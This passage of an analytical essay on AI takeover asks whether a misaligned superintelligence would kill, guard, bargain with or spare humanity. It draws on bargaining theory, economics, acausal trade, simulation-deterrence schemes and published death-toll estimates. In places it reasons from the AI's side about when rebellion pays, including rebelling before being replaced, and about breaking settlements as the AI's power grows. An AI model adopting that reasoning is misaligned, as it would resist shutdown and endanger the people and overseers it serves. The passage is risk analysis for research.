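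Carl Shulman, another researcher who has written about AI takeover, answered in the comments that guarding humans would take few resources. Several superintelligent AI police per person would use little energy compared with what human bodies need, and certainly less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The AI would only need to make more copies of the machines that guarded everything else it had. The guards could also look after the people and run their habitat.

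A rough calculation supports Shulman for an AI with a Dyson swarm. Suppose each person had ten guards, each using 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Guarding eight billion people would take 8,000 gigawatts, which is two parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output. But 8,000 gigawatts is also 40% of all the energy humanity uses now. An AI that had just taken over the world's power stations could hardly spare that much, and its first guards might need far more than 100 watts each. The AI might need fewer guards if it watched chip factories and large power supplies instead of individual people.

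The reply therefore works best for the already dominant AI that Shulman has in mind. It doesn't cover an earlier period in which the AI could be strong enough to kill most people but not yet able to guard them using few resources. Soares could also answer that a perfectly indifferent AI that could kill everyone without risk has no reason to spend any resources on guarding them. But if guarding people takes as few resources as Shulman thinks, the threat of a second superintelligence is no longer a large reason to kill them.

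Guards would have to stop humans from developing advanced AI, and perhaps from doing many other things, so people would survive but could not decide their own future.

Another commenter doubted that humans should be the AI's main worry. A superintelligence would be much better than humans at building the next superintelligence, so its own successors could be a bigger danger to it than anything people built. If so, killing humans would leave most of that danger in place. But an AI can choose not to build a successor, while it can't rely on humans not to build a rival.

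### Would a war kill a few people or nearly everyone?

In some forecasts, billions of people die as a by-product of industry and the rest survive. Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt's notes, finds this unlikely because people who saw that the oceans were going to boil would fight back desperately. They would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die without fighting back, the AI would have to disarm humanity almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to avoid killing them in the takeover, but not enough to avoid killing them with its factories.

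Levin also argues that societies can limit deaths only until their defences fail. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep most patients alive, but if they stop working, the number of deaths can suddenly rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but if it loses, massacres may follow. He loosely compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a third or a half of the passengers. He likewise expects a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or nearly all of them.

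Levin is probably right that humans would resist. Hirshleifer explains that a nation might surrender, even to an enemy it can't appease, in the hope of keeping something. People who expected the AI to take everything would not have that reason to surrender.

The second half of the argument, that defeat would lead to extermination, is weaker. Victors in human wars have usually let most of the defeated population live once it could no longer fight. An AI strong enough to guard people with little effort wouldn't have to kill them to be safe. A failed takeover attempt could also kill a large share of the population without killing nearly everyone, as the Black Death did when it killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. The claim that deaths would be either few or near-total is more plausible if the AI could win but would still have reason to fear the survivors.

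Levin raises another problem that affects every calculation in this section. He says that when present AIs defy humans, it is usually because they have slipped into a hallucinatory or openly malicious persona. An AI like that might attack people even if it expected to lose a great deal by doing so. Human resistance could still defeat it, but wouldn't deter it.

### How the answer changes with the AI's strength

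A weak AI still depends on people for electricity, hardware and labour, so it would probably lose if it attacked. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* says that seeking power is rational for an AI only if its overall incentives favour it. Many takeover plans would require patience, and a patient AI would usually do better to wait while humans built more robots and data centres.

A weak AI might not be able to wait if its developers were about to replace it. Unlike the AI in the decision rule, it also can't count on expanding into space. Suppose it has a 1% chance of expanding if it stays peaceful and a 5% chance if it rebels. Rebellion is then the better gamble for an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, even though the rebellion will probably fail. The AI would be rebelling to gain the resources of the whole universe, and Earth's share of them would be irrelevant.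 A commenter on Soares's post thought such an attempt might well come first, in which case people would already have survived one attack before they faced a stronger AI.

An AI about as strong as humanity may be the most dangerous to people during a takeover. Each side could do the other enormous damage, so C and T would both be large. Christiano thinks a fairly weak AI might carry out threats to make humans back down, or find that it couldn't be sure of its safety without killing them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt similarly expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to win in other ways. He adds that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a while. Leaving aside worlds where industrial expansion causes extinction, he guesses that takeover would kill around 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

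For an overwhelming AI, both risks almost disappear. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources and keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it far below one in a billion. Humans could then do it almost no harm, whether it took Earth or left them alive. A billionth of the universe becomes large enough to matter only at this point, and an AI with no reason at all to value humans would take it.

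## Would trade or a settlement serve the AI better than force?

An AI that can't take Earth safely could offer humans a settlement, a division of resources that both sides accept instead of fighting. War takes time, destroys factories and might end in defeat. Both sides would do better to reach the same result without it, even if the AI cares nothing about people.

### What the AI would accept

In the standard model of such bargains, from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), two states have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war.

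Now suppose an AI would win a war against humanity with probability p, and that the fighting would cost it a share a of whatever is at stake. If the winner takes everything, war is worth p − a to the AI on average. It does better by accepting any larger share, so humans can keep at most

1 − (p − a) = 1 − p + a.

If p is 0.99 and a is 0.02, the AI accepts any share above 97%, and humans can keep at most 3%.

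| AI's chance of losing | Cost of fighting to the AI | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million |
| None | None | Nothing |

When everything the AI could ever obtain is at stake, 1 − p + a equals C, the AI's expected loss from conflict in the decision rule. The rule also includes T, the value of removing humans as a threat, which is not in Fearon's simple model. A settlement would leave humans able to attack later, so the AI would subtract T from what it would otherwise concede. If T were larger than C, the AI would refuse any settlement that didn't also make humans less dangerous.

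The formula gives the largest share humans could get, and they might get much less. They would rather fight than accept less than 1 − p − b, where b is the damage the war would do to them. If p is 0.99 and b is 0.005, that minimum is 0.5%. Both sides would then prefer any human share between 0.5% and 3% to war, and an AI that could make a final offer and stick to it would offer barely more than 0.5%.

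Fearon also assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average size. A risk-averse AI would concede more than the formula implies, as in Forethought's example of an AI that cooperates for 10 cents a day. But an AI with an all-or-nothing goal might concede nothing. If it needed nine-tenths of the galaxies within reach for one project, getting half would be useless to it, and it would rather fight for all of them with even odds of winning.

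### A share of what?

Three percent of Earth's land would be far too little to house and feed eight billion people, but the same share of the Sun's output is about 66 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The difference matters even more for an AI that is almost certain to win. A millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth is about 170 gigawatts, which is less than eight billion human bodies use, let alone what it takes to grow their food. The same fraction of the Sun's total output is about 2,200 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

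How much the AI has reason to concede to avoid a fight depends on what it would lose if defeated. While humans could still destroy it completely, even a one-in-a-million chance of defeat would justify conceding a millionth of everything it could ever reach. Once it has settled other stars, a defeat on Earth might lose it only Earth, and the same chance would justify conceding a millionth of Earth.

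The damage from fighting counts in full in both cases. Fearon measures it relative to the stakes, so if two sides have little to gain from winning, even modest damage is large by comparison. For a patient AI fighting only for Earth's material, even a short delay to its expansion would be a large loss relative to what it could win.

A settlement should also be easier to find because humans and a patient AI want different things. Humans need Earth and its sunlight now, while the AI mainly wants distant stars and an early start. States have often settled disputes by paying for territory. Fearon mentions that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Humans could similarly give up every claim beyond Earth in return for a habitable planet. Working around humans would delay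 the AI a little, and it would lose a tiny share of the resources it could reach. It would still gain from the deal if its risk of losing everything in a war were larger than that share, as long as humans didn't remain a comparable threat afterwards.

### The case that AIs would negotiate

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, applied Fearon's reasoning to AI in a 2024 online discussion of Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argued that war is usually riskier and more wasteful than trade for rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate, even if they share no values. Simple economic models assume that people care nothing for strangers, yet economists who apply these models to firms and countries rarely find that war is the default. Barnett thinks anyone who expects AIs to behave differently should engage with this research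 instead of inventing a separate theory for them.

He is right that misalignment alone doesn't lead to war, since Fearon's formula doesn't depend on whether the two sides have similar values. He also says that the models hold when one side is much stronger. Some deal that both sides prefer to war will still exist in that case, but its terms get worse for the weaker side as the gap in strength widens.

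Critics who accept that the AI would negotiate have asked how much humans could get. Humans could never bargain for more than the AI would lose by defeating or killing them, because it could do that instead. They could threaten to destroy factories and power stations, but if the AI's computers were spread widely enough, even all the world's nuclear weapons might not do enough damage. Meeting people's needs would also take the largest share of the AI's resources in the first years of its expansion. An agreement could therefore prevent a war and still leave most people without enough to live on.

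Dung also found comparisons with human society unpersuasive. He thought that a single human who was powerful enough and cared nothing for other people's freedom or welfare would plausibly try to take control of humanity. Real people and governments rarely meet all these conditions, because they depend on others who could resist them and most care about somebody. This makes it hard to tell how much of the peace among humans comes from the losses that war brings and how much from human values.

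In the same discussion, a commenter described how a war might start even though both sides would gain from a deal. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning and humans think they have a 50% chance. If the AI expects the war to do it damage worth 2% of what is at stake, it insists on at least 97%. If humans expect damage worth 20%, they insist on at least 30%. These demands add up to 127%, so no division can satisfy both.

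Barnett agreed that human irrationality could plausibly cause a war, but he didn't agree that this made war the default. He pointed out that humans are already irrational, yet most of them aren't at war at any given time, and he saw no reason why making one side more rational should lead to more fighting. The commenter answered that people have a lot of evidence about wars between humans and none about wars with AIs, so their estimates about a war with AIs are more likely to be wildly wrong. This seems right, at least for the first such conflict.

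### Why bargaining might fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines these obstacles in detail. He accepts Fearon's model but concludes that bargaining between humans and AIs is especially likely to fail.

Humans and AIs might fail to reach a deal because AIs' military strength is hard to judge. Researchers measure AIs with tests, and nobody knows how to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs have never fought a war that could serve as evidence. Biological weapons might do nothing to machines, and researchers can't reliably work out an AI's plans by inspecting its internal workings. Shared uncertainty wouldn't prevent a deal if both sides made the same estimates, but Goldstein expects AIs and humans to interpret evidence differently. Many people might also assume that an AI can only be a docile tool,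 and be so sure of winning that they see no reason to negotiate.

Talking might not correct these mistakes. Fearon points out that each side has reason to exaggerate its strength and its willingness to fight, so neither can simply believe the other. An AI could prove its strength with a demonstration, but a convincing one might do serious damage or help humans learn how to defend themselves.

Even with perfect information, a deal can fail if one side is growing stronger. Suppose that this year the AI and humanity are evenly matched, and that each would lose 10% of everything at stake by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 40% to each of them on average, so both would prefer an even split. But suppose next year the AI will have a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 2% by fighting. It will then gain by breaking the agreement unless humans accept 3% or less. Humans who foresee this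 have to choose between a war now, worth 40%, and a peace that will soon leave them with about 3%. They would do better to attack, although both sides would prefer an even split that the AI could not break.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down this way. Goldstein notes that rational states may be able to adjust their agreements as they go if power shifts gradually. He fears that AIs will instead gain power in jumps, because new abilities can appear suddenly during training and because AIs may help build their successors.

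Some of the terms humans would most want to negotiate would also change the balance of power. An AI would be weaker in every later dispute if it accepted an off switch, and stronger if humans allowed it to improve itself. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whichever side held the high ground would have had a decisive military advantage.

Humans could keep a way to punish the AI for breaking a promise, such as a device that would destroy something the AI valued unless people kept resetting the device. This would work only until the AI could disable the device. The AI would also need to trust humans not to use it without cause.

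A last obstacle is agreeing on how far a war may spread. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war only 0.1. If one side fights a total war while the other holds back, the aggressor gets 0.3 and the other side gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back only if it expects the other to. Human enemies often rely on limits that are obvious to both, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could offer to spare in return for the safety of human ones, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica.

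For an AI that wants to expand into space, the edge of the atmosphere would be at least as clear a boundary as a coastline. Both sides could easily recognise an agreement that left Earth to humans and everything else to the AI. But the AI's first factories and computers would be on the human side of the boundary, and a Dyson swarm could darken Earth without crossing it.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says that bargaining models don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the losses from conflict shrink as one side becomes far stronger. The last row of the table describes this case. The AI can't lose and would suffer no losses from fighting, so it has no reason to concede anything and Barnett's argument doesn't apply. Humans would have to rely on a promise the AI had made when it was weaker, and the commitment problem makes that promise hard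 to trust.

### What comparative advantage does and doesn't guarantee

Humans who can't damage the AI might still have something to sell. In the decision rule, this would raise K, the value the AI has reason to place on humans.

An AI that is better than people at everything might still have reason to buy from them, because of the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour the AI can make 1,000 chips or 100 kilograms of zinc, while a person can make one chip or two kilograms of zinc. To make a kilogram of zinc, the AI has to give up ten chips, but the person gives up only half a chip. If they trade zinc at five chips a kilogram, the person earns ten chips an hour instead of making one, and the AI gets two kilograms of zinc for ten chips instead of giving up 20 chips to make it itself.

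The AI would never pay this person more than 20 chips an hour, because above that it would do better to make the zinc itself. Suppose that machines on the person's land, using the same water and sunlight, could make 50 chips for every hour the person works. The AI gains ten chips an hour from the trade but could gain 50 by taking the land. If the person had to rent the land, even the highest wage of 20 chips an hour would not be enough to outbid the machines. The principle shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the wage covers what a worker needs to live.

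Yudkowsky makes this point with horses, which people sent to glue factories once they had cars. The horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer always worth the hay they ate. He adds that comparative advantage didn't guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could be worth more than its inhabitants' work. He thinks people who rely on the principle overlook its assumption that everyone's labour continues to exist.

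### When would an AI leave people something?

Thompson imagines an indifferent AI that needs zinc owned by humans, and examines four situations in which it might not simply take everything. In the mildest, governments can punish the AI for stealing by taking back the zinc, fining it, or restricting its electricity, computing power or internet access. Stealing is the AI's best option if nobody responds, but buying is better than stealing and being punished. Humans will punish the theft if enforcement costs them less than losing the zinc, and an AI that expects this will buy. Otherwise it will steal and people will put up with it, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. The same reasoning applies to an AI that pollutes.

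Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong for governments to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people can move some of their production to an area that another AI controls, where they expect to lose less. The AI therefore has to compare one large theft with many smaller ones. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, L what it gets in each later year after people have left, and M what it could get every year by taking a moderate amount. It prefers moderation if

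δ(S − L) ≥ S − M,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's.

Suppose S is 100 tonnes, M is 40 and L is 10. The AI then chooses moderation if δ is at least two-thirds. At a δ of 0.9, taking 40 tonnes a year is worth 400 tonnes in total, while taking everything is worth only 190. The AI never pays for the zinc, but people keep enough of it to make staying worthwhile. This protection depends on the rivals competing. If they agreed to divide up humanity, people would have nowhere better to go.

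Even if a single AI dominates the world and people have nowhere to go, Thompson argues that it would still have a lasting interest in what humans produce, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep working hard. The same inequality applies, but L is now low because people produce less, not because they have left. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might commit to a fixed tax, or to a legal process before taking property, so that people would feel secure enough to produce more.

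The result could still be terrible for people. Thompson says that the same reasoning covers an AI that enslaves them. It would provide food, healthcare and education if doing so increased the total it could extract, and torture would be wasteful if it reduced output. But the AI would have much less reason to support anyone too old or too ill to work.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no reason to care what people produce later. He thinks people could respond by producing only enough for themselves. Robbing them would then hardly be worth the effort, and an AI that wanted more zinc would have to pay for it in advance. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If the zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 40, the AI will pay in advance as long as waiting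 reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth.

People can withhold goods they haven't produced yet, for example by refusing to mine zinc. But they can't withhold the farmland they live on or the sunlight that falls on it, so an AI that wanted those could take them without waiting for anyone to produce them.

### Could the AI do more with the same resources?

Thompson's cases of rival AIs and of a single dominant AI both depend on the assumption that the AI's income falls once it has taken everything, because the people who produced that income have left, stopped working hard or lost the means to work. He argues that human work would remain valuable because the AI could use its own processing power for harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. That gives a busy AI a good reason to hire people, but the reason is weaker if the AI can copy itself to get more workers. It will then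 be short of energy and materials, which people also use.

Yudkowsky writes that it would be "rather odd" if humans could use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could. The AI could use the same land, light and matter to build workers designed for the jobs it wanted done, and those workers would be better trading partners than humans.

In Thompson's inequality, this means raising L. Suppose the AI takes the farmland and uses its own machines to produce 60 tonnes of zinc a year there. It would get 100 tonnes in the first year and 60 in every later year, compared with 40 a year from taxing people, so no value of δ makes moderation the better choice. Patience, which protected people in Thompson's version, now works against them, because even if the AI lost income for several years while building the machines, a patient AI would accept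 that loss in exchange for permanently higher output.

If collectors could turn a third of Earth's sunlight into usable power, the AI would have nearly 3,000 times as much power as humanity uses now. To pay for all of that sunlight, the human economy would have to produce nearly 3,000 times as much value per watt as the AI's machines, which seems very unlikely once those machines are good.

Humans would have a better chance if they had to pay only for their own food. Crops rarely turn more than about 1% of sunlight into food, so a person whose body runs on 100 watts needs at least ten kilowatts of sunlight. Collectors could turn that sunlight into a little over three kilowatts of power, enough to run a few of today's AI processors. Someone who can repair machinery or lay cables might well be worth more than that power to an AI with few robots, but fewer and fewer people would be worth that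 much as robots improved and multiplied.

Trade would protect humans best in the early years, when humans could do the AI the most damage. Goldstein suggests giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would have more to lose from a war. Countries that trade with each other may be less likely to fight, and a rising power that profits from its trading partners has less reason to demand new terms. These rights could keep the peace for a time, but they wouldn't make human work permanently valuable to an AI that could replace it.

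Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a by-product of its industry. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that worse harm would give them more reason to find the money. But even if they offered everything they produced, it might be less than the AI gained from covering their land with factories. The next section considers, among other possibilities, that someone outside humanity might pay on their behalf.

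People might not need to produce anything if they owned enough. Many retired people already live on savings and property, because governments and courts protect what they own. The commenter who disagreed with Barnett doubted that this would last, because humans would consume far more than they produced, and such groups have fared badly in the past, as landlords did after communist takeovers. Many AIs might want to protect all property, including that of humans, because each would have to worry that its own could be taken next, but a single dominant AI would not have that worry.

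## Would small reasons to spare humans be enough?

If humans can neither threaten a superintelligence nor offer it enough in return for sparing them, their survival depends on whether the AI, or someone it deals with, puts any value on them. That value is K in the decision rule. Christiano argued in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* that K needn't be large, because the AI would give up so little by sparing humans.

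Christiano pointed out that most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would make anyone confident it wouldn't care about humans at all. He could see someone putting the chance that it would care slightly about humans at 50%, but not at 10%.

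Soares thinks it would be very hard to make an AI care even slightly about humans in a way that would last after it had become far more capable and had thought its goals through. In his post, he calls this "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of giving an AI goals that humans would want it to have.

### Values picked up in training

Developers train language models to imitate huge amounts of human writing and then reward them for being helpful and polite. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this training could leave a superintelligence with about as much concern for humans as humans would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and took almost no effort or resources.

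Christiano uses humans as evidence. People evolved without any deliberate effort to make them kind to cows, yet he thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the interests of weaker creatures. Anyone who is 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth has to explain why it would be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we can observe. Competition wouldn't remove such a small preference, because an AI would lose almost nothing by having it.

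Soares answers in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many details of how people's minds work. If those details were different in another kind of mind, the result would probably not be something people would recognise as kindness. Yudkowsky has listed about ten of them, including the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others through empathy. Christiano thinks the length of the list supports his own view, because if ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have accidents of their own. He accepts that an AI would stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

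An AI trained on human writing seems fairly likely to have some trace of human values, even though one species is weak evidence about all possible minds. Even Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he doubts that this would save the humans who already exist, because the AI might prefer an improved substitute.

Soares and Yudkowsky develop this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, because they have other preferences too. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit them to suit its other preferences. If it wanted people to get what they wished for, it might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone's destruction. An AI that behaves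 well 95% of the time today is therefore not 95% of the way to giving humans a good future. One reader of Greenblatt's notes expected an AI with distorted human values to fill its computers with crude simulated people who praised its work all day.

### Respect for whoever is already there

An AI might instead leave humans alone because they already exist. A commenter on Soares's post thought that AIs trained on human culture would probably come to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't kill the humans it found, even though it wouldn't create any if there were none. It also wouldn't replace them with people it considered better, because this kind of respect forbids killing someone to make room for someone else.

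Greenblatt thinks people commonly have preferences like this. Even someone who mostly judged actions by the total good they did probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Christiano adds that when ordinary people try to help someone who hates the help, they notice and try something else. He doesn't think an AI would need a perfect theory of human welfare to see that people don't want to die.

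Human respect for others has limits, though. One critic of Greenblatt imagined a planet whose inhabitants sincerely wanted to build an AI that would turn them and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force. A superintelligence might find some human choices equally foolish and interfere with people it did not want to kill. During his exchange with Christiano, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans alive but warp them.

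Respect for existing beings would protect people better than any other motive an AI might have of its own, but nobody has shown that training produces a form of it that would persist after a takeover.

### A slight preference may not earn a slight share

A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI could prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still never choose it, because something else would always be worth more. The reader gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents when both have the same price. Instead of spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples, this person will buy only peaches unless they get tired of them.

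Another reader imagined an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses for its own purposes. It would lose as many points by killing eight billion people as it would gain from eight million stars, and the reader expected it to slow its expansion to save them. But at Ord's rate, with his lowest estimate of the number of stars, more than 6,000 stars move out of reach every second, so the AI would accept a delay of only about 20 minutes. It would have to value each person at nearly two stars to accept the 27-day delay from setting aside 5% of a fast-growing economy.

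Greenblatt replied to the peach example that by a slight motivation he means the AI would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever it had, not just that it has some preference. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't do this for humans. His answer is consistent, but it makes slight motivation harder to get, because the AI needs either a habit of giving small shares to minor causes or a rule against killing that it doesn't weigh against gaining resources.

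### Payment from aliens

An AI that didn't care about humans might still meet aliens who did, and sell people to them. There could be many alien civilisations, so some might care even if most didn't. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save copies of people's brains for such a sale, but he thinks most people would call what happened to them death.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave a 5% to 10% chance that aliens would help, whether through a later sale or a bargain at a distance. He thought they would help only if they were sad that humans in particular were gone, because aliens who merely liked happy beings could create a trillion of their own.

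An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would also want a lot in return for sparing humans. A 27-day delay would lose it about a fifth of a galaxy. If it expected a 10% chance of finding a buyer, it would need more than two galaxies in exchange for living humans. Scanning people's brains might take less time, and the AI could store the scans for billions of years without ever running them. It would have reason to choose whichever option lost it the least, so this motive is more likely to lead it to preserve information about people than to keep them alive on Earth.

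### Bargains with parties the AI never meets

Some philosophers and AI researchers think two parties could trade without communicating. Each would work out what the other wanted and provide it, expecting the other to reason the same way. They call this acausal trade because neither side can cause anything to happen to the other.

For example, according to one interpretation of quantum physics, chance events split the world into many branches. Humans might build a superintelligence that shares their goals in some branches and lose control to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips in others. The successful humans could make some paperclips to reward that AI for sparing people in its own branch. Even without such an exchange, the AI could treat its own kindness as evidence that distant minds were being kind to things it valued, because many minds in a very large universe might reason as it does.

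Christiano thinks the argument from similar minds is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about whatever matters greatly to evolved civilisations. Soares says the argument has seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has looked at it closely. Neither has experimental evidence. The argument can only work on an AI that makes decisions in the way the argument assumes, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

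### Could the AI suspect that it was in a test?

Matolcsi (2024) turns the same idea into a concrete plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later discussed it as "anthropic capture".

Suppose humans do succeed and settle much of the universe. They could use a small part of it to simulate worlds like ours at the moment a misaligned AI takes over. If the simulated AI spares people and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the humans running the simulation reward it with ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether its world is real before it makes the change, it gets at most a computer to run on.

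An AI that took over the real Earth wouldn't know that its world was real. If it spared humans, it would lose one planet in the real world but gain ten in a simulation. A paperclip AI that thought it was probably in a simulation would spare them. It would have to commit early by changing its own code, while it was still too limited to tell whether its world was real. The new code would still prevent it from harming people after it had settled many stars and realised that nobody would simulate so much.

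The payment needs to be larger than Matolcsi's example implies, because sparing humans delays the AI as well as denying it a planet. Let q be the share of civilisations like ours that keep control of their superintelligence. Suppose each of them simulates n AIs and pays P to each one that spares humans. An AI that can't tell which world it is in, and values resources in proportion to their amount, gains by sparing humans if

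q × n × P > (1 − q) × G.

The total that each successful civilisation gives up, n × P, must therefore exceed G × (1 − q)/q. If one civilisation in five succeeds, this minimum is four times G, which for a 27-day delay is about one part in 17 billion of reachable resources. Matolcsi suggests that humanity could commit a billionth, which would be enough if more than about one civilisation in 70 succeeded. Ten planets for each AI would be enough only if there were an enormous number of simulations.

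Soares doubts that q is large enough. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't have to believe that it succeeds in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be settled in nearly all of them. If success depended on 75 events that each had even odds, only about one branch in 4 × 10^22 would succeed. There are roughly that many stars within reach, so Soares concludes that the survivors could hardly buy the losers a single star with everything they owned. Matolcsi sees no reason to start counting branches from today, and more might succeed if the count began 200 years ago.

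Soares also objects that successful humans wouldn't know what to offer, because one misaligned AI might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. This is less of a problem for the simulation plan, since most AIs could use extra planets for whatever they wanted. Soares also suspects that successful humans would rather spend their resources on their own future. Matolcsi answers that only a few of them would need to contribute, and he promises to do so himself.

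The plan also requires the AI to make a commitment that its more capable successors will keep. If, like Gans's paperclip AI, it had trouble controlling a more powerful agent, it might not be able to pass that commitment on.

Matolcsi expects a better bargain with an AI that wants only to survive or to finish one limited task. Successful humans could guarantee a simulated AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals. They could give it a 50% chance of survival if it merely spared people, and at most 25% if it harmed them needlessly. An AI that mainly feared being switched off would then have strong reason to cooperate.

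### Preferences that would harm people

Training might also leave an AI with harmful preferences about humans. It might want to make people obey every law, or turn Earth into an ideal ecosystem, and kill or remake people to do it. If even very small preferences can decide whether humans live, harmful ones like these can too.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt doubts that such motives would last, because an AI that thought about its goals would probably come to want something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive. But he says an AI might threaten to hurt people to extract something from another party that cared about them, which could leave people worse off than dead.

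Training seems more likely to produce an AI that wants to please humans than one that wants them dead. But wanting to please people can still go badly wrong in the ways Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### How Greenblatt reaches his estimate

Greenblatt first considers industrial expansion. He thinks an AI is about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and that such a motive would fail about 20% of the time. This gives roughly a 70% chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough to keep humans alive.

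Even without impatience or races between AIs, an AI with a slight motive to spare humans might never get round to acting on it. People and organisations rarely carry out their smallest priorities, however little they require, and a busy superintelligence might be the same.

He also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive and would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for it. This lowers the failure rate to about 15%, so slight motives are present and sufficient about 72% of the time. After allowing for AIs that might not want rapid industry at all, he estimates that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people in 25% of takeovers and everyone in 15%.

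He adds an 8% chance that an AI deliberately kills many people, including a 4% chance that it kills everyone. The last part of his estimate is the takeover itself, which he expects to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

If these three risks of extinction are independent, they combine to about 22%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects around 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to around 50% of everyone alive. He counts people as dead if an AI scans their brains against their will and they would still object after thinking it over, or if it changes them into someone very different.

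This result depends mostly on the 85% chance that the AI would care at least a little. The reader who doubted that aliens would help put that chance, for any reason, at only 10% to 15%. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, industry would kill a large fraction of people in nearly 90% of takeovers. With a 50% chance of caring, it would do so in almost 60%.

Greenblatt told another reader that his confidence in an AI having small reasons to spare humans came perhaps 60% from trade with outsiders and 40% from the AI's own preferences, though he wasn't sure. His estimate therefore depends more on aliens, distant bargains and simulations than on kindness, and the first three are the hardest to test.

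### Other estimates

| Source | Estimate, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 50% of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |
| Greenblatt, earlier | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die, with a 33% chance of extinction |
| Christiano | about a 50% chance that most people die |
| Levin | 89% of people die on average |

Greenblatt later lowered his estimates to a 40% chance that more than half of people die and a 20% chance that more than 99% do. He changed his mind after thinking about it more, since no new data could have settled the question.

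Christiano's figure comes from a wider set of forecasts laid out in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for AIs that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AIs that other AIs have built. He gives an 11% chance that a takeover kills most humans within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. That is half the chance of a takeover, but some of the later takeovers could happen after those ten years, so his numbers allow for a higher than 11% chance that a takeover eventually kills most humans.

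Levin expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that it leaves at most a tiny remnant of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. His average death toll of 89% for takeovers seems to count only the first two outcomes as takeovers. The average should also include any takeover in which the AI kills almost nobody, and this could lower it a great deal. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore be closer on how many people would die than their figures are.

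All of these numbers are subjective estimates. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and says that moving from 25% to 90% probably shouldn't change what people do about the risk. Christiano says the same of his own estimate, because he considers even a 10% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable.

### What the survivors would have

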